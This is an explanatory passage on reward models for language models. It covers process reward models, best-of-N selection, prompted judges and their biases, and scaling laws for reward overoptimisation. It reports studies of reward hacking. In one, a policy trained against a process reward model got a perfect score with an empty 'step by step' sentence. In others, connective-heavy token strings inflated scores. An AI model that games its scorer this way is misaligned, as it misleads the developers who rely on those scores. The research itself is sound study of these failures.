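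This comparison was confounded because the two models had learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, which the large process reward model labelled in place of humans. At every amount of data, step labels produced better reward models than either final-answer labels or the large model's verdicts on whole solutions. Those verdicts also penalised bad reasoning behind a right answer, so the advantage of step labels came partly from showing where the error was. An earlier study of grade-school problems had found little difference between step labels and final-answer labels, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to its smaller number of step labels.

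They also tested the large models on recent exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in training, with 100 samples per question:

| Exam | Questions | Process reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
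| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The outcome reward model scored lower than majority voting on all three AP exams, and scored higher overall only because of its results on the AMC, a harder mathematics competition.

GSM8K and MATH are now largely solved, so developers have little use for them as tests of strong models. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need 10 quadrillion parameters to reach 80% on GSM8K through fine-tuning alone. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gets 85% with a single answer, according to Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 gets 88% on the 500 MATH problems. The early findings about selection still matter because developers use the same procedure on problems that models often get wrong.

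### When a vote beats the reward model

Li and colleagues found the AP and AMC pattern again with newer reward models. They sorted MATH problems by how often the policy solved them and drew 32 samples for each. Majority voting did better on the easy problems and best-of-N on the hard ones. When most samples already agree on the right answer, overruling them can only do harm, but when the right answer is in the minority, majority voting misses it and only a good reward model can pick it out.

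As the number of samples grew, the reward models more often replaced a right choice with a wrong one. Li and colleagues looked at the highest-scoring wrong solution to each problem and found that its final answer had usually come up fewer than five times among the samples. They attribute this to reward models learning from a narrow range of solutions and misjudging unusual ones. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the policy's output more random, produced more of these rare wrong answers and made best-of-N less accurate.

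Their remedy, called CRISP, groups solutions by final answer and adds up the scores in each group, so a single outlier counts for less. If all the samples agree, it returns their shared answer. Otherwise it samples again, starting from the opening steps of high-scoring solutions. With Llama 3.1 and a process reward model, this raised accuracy on MATH from 62% to 67%. Grouping alone can't account for the gain, because a simpler method that only weights the votes by score stayed at 62%. Lightman and colleagues had also tried weighting votes by score and saw no noticeable benefit.

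### Process reward models as training targets

Lightman and colleagues used their process reward model only to select solutions and left the generator unchanged. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a policy is trained to maximize such a model's scores. They used open process reward models from Skywork and Alibaba's Qwen team, which score each solution between 0 and 1.

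Tiwari and colleagues began by editing solutions. Rewording them or changing their length moved the average score by no more than 0.04, as expected of a good scorer. Edits that broke the logic had uneven effects. Inserting a false assumption cut the Qwen model's score by 0.78 on average, though some of the corrupted solutions kept high scores, and it cut the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's score by only 0.15. Deleting the question lowered the Qwen model's score by only 0.07. They conclude that process reward models detect fluency and don't verify reasoning. That fits the Skywork model better than the Qwen model, which did penalise many errors.

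Next they searched for strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. A 100-token string, typically full of connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus", raised the smallest Skywork model's average score on eight new solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's score rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and the Qwen model's score fell. *EST-PRM* (2026), a separate stress test, also found that the most damaging edit differed between models. Padding solutions with extra steps was the most damaging edit for the Qwen model but not for Skywork's.

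In the last experiment, Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on 2024 AIME problems, using a process reward model as the only source of reward. When the small Skywork model supplied the reward, the policy's average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but its accuracy never rose above 3–4%. To find out what had raised the scores, they reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 for the untrained policy, so 43% of the gain had come from wording. The other 57% survived the rewording, but accuracy was so low that better mathematics can hardly explain it.

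The policy trained against the Qwen model ended up answering every problem with the same sentence, which said it would solve the problem step by step. Its score reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 training steps, though it solved no problems. The Qwen model checks for mistakes, and a solution's score is that of its worst step, so a solution that makes no mathematical claims loses no points. Reinforcement learning made this empty solution the policy's entire output, but best-of-N would rarely run into the flaw, because a generator seldom writes empty solutions and selection can multiply their frequency by at most N.

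The conditions were severe because the policy was small, could solve almost none of the problems, and got no reward for a correct final answer, so training had few good solutions to reinforce. A stronger policy might do better. Still, the experiment shows that resisting one attack is poor evidence that a reward model is safe to train against, because the Qwen model had completely withstood the token search.

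Step labels may also be less necessary than the 2023 results suggested. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a verifier that reasons in writing before it judges a solution, and rewards it only for a correct verdict on the outcome. The verifier still gets better at checking individual steps, because checking them helps it reach the correct verdict.

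### Inferring the question from the answer

All of these reward models read the question and the answer together. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) propose FLIP, a method that shows the model only the answer and has it infer the instruction that most plausibly produced that answer. The score is the word overlap between the inferred instruction and the real prompt. FLIP is meant for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which take little compute to run but are poor at judging answers directly.

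Suppose someone asks "Which animal symbolises the United States?" and the answer is about pandas. The model might guess that the question was "Which animal symbolises China?" Three of the guess's four words appear in the real question, a precision of 0.75, and they cover three of its six words, a recall of 0.5. FLIP uses the harmonic mean of the two, known as the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.5}{0.75 + 0.5} = 0.6$$

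A right answer would let the model guess something closer to the real question and would score higher.

Wang and colleagues tested FLIP with 13 small models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model must pick the best of four answers. Scores on the benchmark correlate with best-of-N performance across 113 reward models. FLIP chose correctly 34.5% of the time on average. Three ways of prompting the same models as judges scored between 17.3% and 21.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so they were weak baselines. FLIP did best at identifying off-topic answers, with 59.6%. A mathematics solution with an arithmetic slip usually reveals the question as clearly as a correct one does, and FLIP scored only 27.2% on mathematics, barely better than chance.

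Even so, FLIP picked better answers than the small judges did in best-of-16 tests on four benchmarks, including MATH. In GRPO training with a 4-billion-parameter scorer, it raised a policy's average over five benchmarks from 62.3 to 64.9, against 64.1 for a judge of the same size. On the undergraduate mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 89.1 to 93.0 with FLIP and to 91.8 with the judge, so most of that gain didn't depend on FLIP. Repeating the prompt in an answer can inflate its FLIP score. When Wang and colleagues pasted a paraphrase of the prompt into bad answers, FLIP's accuracy dropped, though it still beat the judges under comparable attacks. FLIP also can't be used without modification when the right response is a refusal.

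### Turning selected answers into training data

Best-of-N takes a lot of computation if every user's question needs dozens of samples. Developers can instead sample once, during training, and fine-tune the starting model on the selected answers in the same way as on human demonstrations. This teaches the model to write such answers at the first attempt. Lambert describes this method, called rejection sampling, as one of the most widely used and least documented in preference training.

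The developer also has to decide whether to select the best answer to each prompt or the highest-scoring answers overall. In Lambert's example, which has five prompts and four answers to each, the best answers to the prompts score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the five highest scores overall would select two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Since scores aren't comparable across prompts, the fifth prompt's low scores may not mean that its answers are worse. Choosing the best answer to each prompt avoids that comparison.

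According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta relied on rejection sampling for the early rounds of RLHF on its chat models and later ran PPO on the result. It sampled only from its largest, 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller ones on that model's selected answers. The smaller models therefore also learned from any answers the reward model had wrongly preferred.

Developers often repeat the process. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes a version in which each round takes 2,048 prompts, samples 32 answers to each, fine-tunes the current model on the best ones and starts again from the new model. The effect of selection compounds across rounds. If fine-tuning reproduced the selected distribution perfectly, two rounds of best-of-32 would be equivalent to choosing the best of 1,024 answers from the original model. That would move the policy up to 5.9 nats from the original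 model, further than choosing the best of 400, where Cobbe and colleagues' accuracy peaked, with only 64 samples per prompt in total. Real fine-tuning is less exact, but a developer who keeps N small in each round can still over-optimise over several rounds.

For mathematics, developers can filter solutions by checking them against a known final answer instead of using a reward model. *B-STaR* (2024) describes methods that keep only solutions with the correct answer. Some of these methods sample from the latest model in every round but retrain from scratch each time. Developers also use rejection sampling after reinforcement learning. They filter a trained reasoning model's output and mix it with other data into fine-tuning sets of around 800,000 examples, according to the survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025). Fluent wording doesn't affect an answer check, but solutions that reach the right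 number by bad reasoning still pass, and the model then learns to imitate that reasoning.

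## Evaluation metrics and reward models tested on each other's tasks

Developers also score text to evaluate finished systems. Researchers in machine translation and summarisation have been building programs for this, called evaluation metrics, for more than twenty years. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that metrics and reward models do the same job, which is to score the quality of generated text. A metric usually measures one well-defined quality, such as the accuracy of a translation, while a reward model often has to cover many, from tone to refusals.

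### Two separate literatures

The first reward models for text were evaluation metrics. BLEU and ROUGE, both from the early 2000s, count the words and phrases that an output shares with a human-written reference. In the 2010s, researchers used reinforcement learning to train translation and summarisation systems to raise such scores, and some systems learned to write disfluent text that shared many words with the reference. Later metrics that compare meaning reduced this problem. RLHF, however, grew out of separate work on games and robots. Stiennon and colleagues checked how well ROUGE matched their labellers' choices, but Gehrmann points out that they didn't try the newer metrics.

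To measure how separate the fields are, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025, together with the works they cite. A cited work counted as metrics research if its title or abstract contained "metric", and as reward-model research if it contained "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy". Citations between the fields made up less than 10% of the total, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to other reward-model papers. But only 15–20% of the citations in metrics papers counted as metrics research by this method, which makes the low share between fields less striking. Gehrmann chose keywords that would miss relevant papers rather than include irrelevant ones, and advises caution about the exact figures.

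### A translation metric on a reward-model benchmark

In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) tested reward models in 23 languages. One part of the benchmark tests whether a model can pick which of two translations human translators rated higher. To make hard pairs, they took five translations of the same text, removed the best and the worst, and chose two of the other three with similar ratings. Models did much worse on these pairs than on pairs of the best and worst translations. They concluded that reward models need more sophisticated mechanisms for hard cases, but they hadn't tried a translation metric.

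Gehrmann compared CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, with the two models that had done best on the hard pairs, GPT-4o and Cohere's multilingual Aya Expanse 32B. Both were prompted to act as judges. The table shows the percentage of hard pairs that each model judged correctly, where guessing would give 50%. It also includes Eurus RM 7B, a trained reward model from the original benchmark tests.

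| Translation | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | Eurus RM 7B | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 71 | 62 | 59 | 59 |
| English to German | 61 | 69 | 61 | 68 |
| Chinese to English | 77 | 76 | 74 | 59 |
| English to Chinese | 80 | 79 | 82 | 86 |

CometKiwi did best on translations into Chinese, but two other language models in the original tests scored 85% there. Each direction also has only 100 pairs, so every score has a margin of error of 7 to 10 points. The largest gap between CometKiwi and GPT-4o is on Chinese to English, where GPT-4o leads by 18 points. CometKiwi averages 68% over the four directions, and the two larger language models average about 72% each.

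Gehrmann concludes that the sophisticated mechanisms already exist. The numbers support this for translations into German and Chinese, but not into English. On the German and Chinese translations, a metric with less than a fiftieth of Aya's parameters does about as well as Aya.

### Prompted judges on a summarisation benchmark

The second experiment was the reverse of the first. *SEAHORSE* (2023), a Google project, collected ratings of about 96,000 summaries in six languages. Raters answered several questions, including whether the article supports everything in the summary. The project also fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model to predict their answers. Gehrmann gave the raters' instructions to several general language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked them for a yes or no. The experiment covered 7,793 of the 18,330 test examples, because the data for summaries of how-to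 guides weren't available.

The prompted judges' verdicts correlated with the human ratings at 0.42 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 for the dedicated model. Most of the judges beat an older model trained to recognise whether one text follows from another (0.43), and all of them beat ROUGE (0.13).

This comparison is only approximate. The dedicated model's 0.59 matches the figure *SEAHORSE* reports for its full test set, so it probably includes the how-to guides that the judges were not tested on. The dedicated model also appears to benefit from giving graded scores, which usually correlate better with yes-or-no ratings than yes-or-no verdicts do.

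The judges matched the raters 70–74% of the time, while two raters agreed 73% of the time. Even a perfect predictor would match a single rater only 73% to 84% of the time, by the same reasoning as for InstructGPT's labels, so the judges may have been close to the limit. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, so they probably share a standard that differs somewhat from the raters'. The dedicated model had instead learned the raters' standard from their labels.

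Gehrmann acknowledges that quirks in the annotations may have put the judges at a disadvantage, and that earlier comparisons of judges with dedicated metrics conflict. He therefore concludes only that it is unclear whether judges have caught up with dedicated metrics on this task. Judges are still useful where nobody has labelled enough data to train a dedicated model.

### How prompted judges go wrong

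Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, used a typical LLM-as-a-judge prompt to compare pairs of unnamed responses to users' requests. This method needs no training data, and over 50,000 judgements from five models cost about $157.

Language-model judges can favour an answer because of its position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges the same pairs of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost exactly even. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, picked one position about 69% of the time. Repeating the test doesn't reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B made the same mistakes each time, so its test–retest reliability was 0.992.

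The usual remedy for a judge's preference for one position is to judge each pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie. This keeps the preference from helping either system, but it leaves fewer pairs with a winner. Han and Kim used this method, and their judges gave the same verdict in both orders on 79% to 89% of pairs.

Judges have also tended to favour longer answers, though this bias may now be much smaller. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for every judge, far lower than studies from around 2023 suggest. They used a single comparison prompt and turned off the built-in reasoning of seven models, and they warn against assuming that the bias has disappeared elsewhere.

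A judge may also prefer its own answers. This is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better, so researchers compare the judge's choices with people's. Arena, which runs a website where users vote between anonymous models' answers, reported in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (September 2026) that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans prefer those responses.

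Han and Kim tested whether judges favour models from their own developer, and found that some did and others did not. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored Anthropic's systems an average of 0.10 higher than human voters did, and other developers' systems 0.07 lower. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured Google's systems by a similar margin. But Claude Haiku 4.5 scored Anthropic's systems lower than voters did, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's systems over OpenAI's.

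Raw agreement with people can make a judge look better than it is, because some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the two agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If a judge and a person agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.6. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with expert preferences, the judges in Norman and colleagues' study matched the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but their κ was only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement of about a third. Chance agreement at that rate would only lower 85% to a κ of about 0.78, so it can't explain the whole gap. Ties probably account for much of the rest, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that the experts called ties.

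### Ranking answers and ranking systems

A judge can get many individual comparisons wrong and still rank systems correctly. Suppose system A gives the better answer in 60% of its comparisons with system B, and a judge gets 30% of its verdicts wrong at random. The judge will favour A in 54% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). A still ranks first, but the smaller margin means that a developer needs about six times as many comparisons to be equally sure. A far more accurate judge can rank the systems wrongly if its errors all favour one of them. If A is better in 52% of comparisons and the judge gets only 5% of its verdicts wrong, all in B's favour, A's measured win rate is 47%, and more comparisons will not correct the ranking.

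A judge's errors harm a ranking of systems most when they favour one system. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that when there are two possible scores, such as right and wrong, a judge that behaves the same way for every system gives enough information to rank them. With three or more possible scores, it may not. Suppose answers can deserve 0, 1 or 2 points. System A's answers always deserve 1. System B's deserve 2 points 60% of the time and 0 otherwise, so its average should be 1.2. A judge that mistakes half of all 1-point answers for 2-point answers, and scores the rest correctly, will give A an average of 1.5 and B 1.2, even though it treats both systems alike.

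*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that ordering judges by their accuracy on single answers gave a substantially different result from ordering them by how well they ranked systems. A judge chosen for its accuracy on single answers can therefore be the wrong one for a leaderboard.

Han and Kim compared judges with human voters on 4,000 comparisons of nine systems, each with a vote from the user who had asked the question. They predicted that judges would often disagree with individual votes but would rank the systems much as people did. Agreement with individual votes was low, as predicted (κ from 0.05 to 0.30), partly because a single user's vote is noisy. The rankings varied much more than expected. Of the 36 pairs of systems, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ordered two differently from the human votes, Opus 5.5 and Claude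 Sonnet 5.5 six, and GPT-6 Luna 15. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result. The disagreements don't show that the larger Claude models judged badly, because voters may reward presentation where a stronger judge rewards correctness.

Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced the human preference with only 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 system pairs with a clear human winner. Eight of those pairs required at least 50 human votes to reach the same reliability. When such a judge agrees with people about which system is better, its verdicts are less noisy than individual human votes. Opus did not reliably reproduce the human preference on eight pairs at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts.

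Developers without human votes often check a judge's conclusion with a judge from another company. In this study, that check mainly filtered out Luna's mistakes. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 of 23 system pairs and was right on seven of them. Requiring Haiku to agree left eight conclusions, seven of them right, and 15 pairs with no conclusion. Checking Haiku and Flash-Lite against each other didn't help, since both were right on the same 22 pairs and wrong on the same one. A small set of human votes would show which judge to trust.

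### When the size of a score matters

A scorer is calibrated if the size of its scores matches what they are supposed to measure. For example, among answers it gives an 80% chance of being correct, about 80% should be correct. Best-of-N doesn't need calibration, because it uses only the order of the scores. If one scorer gives three answers 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, both select the third.

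In GRPO training, the same two sets of scores have different effects. With the first scorer, the group's average is 0.4 and the middle answer falls below it, so training makes that answer less likely. With the second, the average is 0.6 and the middle answer is above it, so training makes it more likely.

GRPO can also exaggerate meaningless differences. If eight equally good answers get scores that differ by only a hundredth of a point, dividing by the group's standard deviation turns those differences into full-sized rewards and penalties. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) found that leading reward models are oversensitive to small differences. For all four models tested, grouping similar scores improved the balance between ignoring meaningless differences and noticing real ones. How large a difference to ignore depends on how training uses the scores.

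Calibration also matters for evaluation whenever a developer averages scores or sets a pass mark. The judge that scored 1-point answers as 2-point answers gave the wrong ranking because its scores were miscalibrated. Common tests don't detect such errors. RewardBench 2, for example, checks how often a reward model picks the best answer. Gehrmann suspects that ignoring calibration is one reason benchmark results predict training results poorly.

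A high correlation with human scores doesn't guarantee that a judge's scores are accurate either. In *REAL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that the predictor with the smallest average squared error also has the highest possible correlation, and that multiplying its scores by a positive number or adding a constant leaves that correlation unchanged. A judge that gives every essay two points too many on a ten-point scale has the same correlation as it would without the extra points. It ranks the essays equally well but passes too many of them.

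### Grading with the scorer that trained the system

Training against a scorer, or using it to select answers, favours answers it overrates as well as good ones, so the same scorer will overstate the improvement. Suppose, for example, that a score is the sum of an answer's quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 16 answers will score about 2.5 points above average, with half of that gain coming from quality and half from error. The scorer that chose the answer shows the full gain of 2.5, while a second scorer with unrelated errors shows the true gain of about 1.25. Reinforcement learning can make the gap much wider. The policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained against Qwen's process reward model got a perfect score from it without solving any problems.

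Switching to another judge solves this only if it makes different errors. If the two scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second shows a gain of about 1.9. The errors of judges from different companies may well be correlated this much or more. In Han and Kim's data, the three cheaper judges all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of the comparisons where each picked a winner. If their disagreements were independent, the figure would be 3.5%. Some of this excess comes from users who voted for the worse answer, since every good judge would then disagree with the vote.

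Developers may also reuse a scorer without noticing. They often use metrics to label training data for reward models, and Gehrmann says they pay little attention to which ones. If they later evaluate the finished system with one of those metrics, the score measures how well the system learned to produce what that metric rates highly.

Gehrmann wants research on evaluation metrics and research on reward models to share methods but not merge. Researchers would test new scoring methods on both kinds of benchmark, and share their practices for collecting data, handling ties and checking calibration. But Gehrmann argues that neither kind of scorer can replace the other, because of Goodhart's law. A scorer may match people's preferences on ordinary answers but fail on rare ones, and optimising for its scores can make those rare answers common. Merging the fields could also leave everyone optimising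 for a few shared benchmarks.

A metric and a reward model built from the same language model and the same preference data will probably share many errors, even if they were developed in different fields. To grade a trained model independently, developers need a scorer that wasn't used in training and whose errors have different sources from the reward model's. They also need some fresh human judgements to check that the scorer works.

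## How quality falls as a reward model's score is pushed up

A reward model's score can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving, as Cobbe and colleagues saw on school mathematics. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how quality rose and then fell on open-ended requests, and fitted formulas to the pattern.

### A large reward model in place of people

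Detecting small differences in quality takes many human comparisons, and fitting a curve requires measuring quality at many points. Gao and colleagues therefore used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" model, treating its score as the true quality. A policy wrote two answers to each prompt, and the gold model labelled the one it scored higher as better. The team kept 10,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

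They then pushed up the proxy score, either with best-of-N or by training the policy with PPO, and recorded how the gold score changed. Across experiments they varied the size of the proxy, the number of comparisons, the size of the policy and the KL penalty. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold score to a variance of one.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When choosing from 10 samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", but from 100 it picked an answer about tornadoes. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results on a single prompt are noisy, but averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose smoothly and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

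### The two curves and where they peak

The formulas use $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one. The gain in gold score is

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for best-of-N and reinforcement learning respectively. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) Each method and each proxy has its own fitted values.

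Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several on their data, so the formulas describe the pattern without explaining it. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$ and probably fails near there. The team chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then passed a good test by predicting the results for up to 60,000.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N:

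$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{BoN}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning:

$$\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

Take invented coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. Best-of-N then peaks at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which the earlier formula for best-of-N converts to about 150 samples. The rest of the invented curve looks like this:

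| Samples (N) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few samples. Going past the point of best quality is also slow here, because each further unit of $d$ takes far more samples than the last.

After its peak, the reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly than the best-of-N curve. At twice the distance where it peaks, it keeps 61% of its peak gain, whatever the coefficients, while the best-of-N curve has no gain left at twice its own peak distance. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further for the same gain. KL divergences therefore aren't comparable between the two methods, and a limit tuned on one shouldn't be carried over to the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the methods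 looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Part of the difference arises because some methods use KL divergence less efficiently. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the largest gain in the optimised score that any method could achieve at each KL divergence. On a summarisation task and a safety task, best-of-N came close to that limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. At the highest KL divergences, however, best-of-N needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt.

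Quality falls only if the link between score and quality changes as the policy moves, as it does when a proxy keeps rewarding length that no longer helps. Gao and colleagues think that such failures, on answers unlike the training data, account for most of the $\beta$ term. Independent, normally distributed error in the proxy can't explain the fall. In the earlier best-of-16 example, such error accounted for half of the gain in score, but quality still rose.

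### Bigger reward models and more comparisons

With the policy and data fixed, larger proxies did better, and the coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fitted every proxy, and only $\beta$ changed, shrinking as the proxies grew. In the formula above, a smaller $\beta$ makes the peak later and higher.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and improved less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, so the larger policy didn't exploit the proxy any more than the smaller one did. This comparison covers only two policies, both small by current standards.

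Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score, provided they were new. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes through the same 2,000 reduced it only to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

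Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ and prove that

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the limit on the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm arises because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $m$ normally distributed values exceeds their average by only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$.

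The test used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for $M$. Returns therefore diminish steeply, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearly a better fit than $\log M$ only for the larger proxies. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

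The formula also suggests that the KL limit should grow with $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. A higher limit risks over-optimisation, and a lower one misses possible gains. Aouad and colleagues checked their law on best-of-N and on reweighted samples, which approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning, but they did not train any policies.

### What a synthetic gold score leaves out

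Of 30,000 answers to the riddle, the one the proxy scored highest was about a pothole. The gold model scored that answer 0.55, higher than "A sponge", so it counts as an improvement in the experiment even though "A sponge" is the riddle's accepted answer. The curves measure the gap between a proxy and the source of its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work.

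The proxies and the gold model were also all versions of GPT-3, so they may have shared errors that a human judge would have caught. If so, quality as people judge it would peak earlier than the curves show. The labels contained no disagreement, unlike human labels. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may not hold for a policy that can deliberately manipulate its reward model, which the policies they tested could not do.

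The same general pattern has appeared in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that with methods such as DPO, quality also rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point. The original DPO paper had left open whether this would happen, and the later results show that doing without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

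### Whether a proxy can be unhackable

A perfect remedy would be a proxy whose score can never rise while true quality falls. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when such a proxy exists. They call a proxy hackable if some policy A gets a higher proxy reward than another policy B but a lower true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. Each clean room has a true value of one point, but the proxy gives points only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, because no set of clean rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while having a lower true value. A proxy that gives points only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but has a lower true value.

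Even the good proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose policy A always cleans only the attic, while policy B always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The proxy scores A at 1 and B at 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward unhackable if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. They prove that when the available policies include some policy and every small variation on it, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as the weights. Unless the two sets of weights point in the same direction, some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other.

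The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It assumes nothing about how the optimiser searches. Language models sample tokens and give each one some probability, so they have the small variations the theorem needs. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies with nearly the highest proxy reward. It also applies under a KL limit, because the policies within the limit still include all the small variations on the starting model.

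A hackable reward model can still be useful, because the definition of hackable is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the difference, even if no training run would ever move from one to the other. The definition is also symmetric, so it includes cases where the proxy gives little reward to excellent behaviour. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot trained to wash dishes, which is unlikely to learn to solve climate change along the way. When there are only finitely many policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. The InstructGPT reward model was almost certainly hackable, yet training against it clearly improved the answers.

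*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly, as occurring only when the optimised policy is worse than the policy it started from. On the invented best-of-N curve, quality begins to fall at 150 samples, but hacking by this definition begins only beyond 24 million. The theorem does rule out any guarantee that the proxy is safe against unlimited optimisation, so developers have to limit the optimisation or make the errors harder to exploit.

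### Limiting the optimiser

The KL penalty is the standard way to limit how far training moves a model from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that it worked only as a form of early stopping. A stronger penalty made training settle at a shorter distance from the starting model, but the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this result could depend on their training settings.

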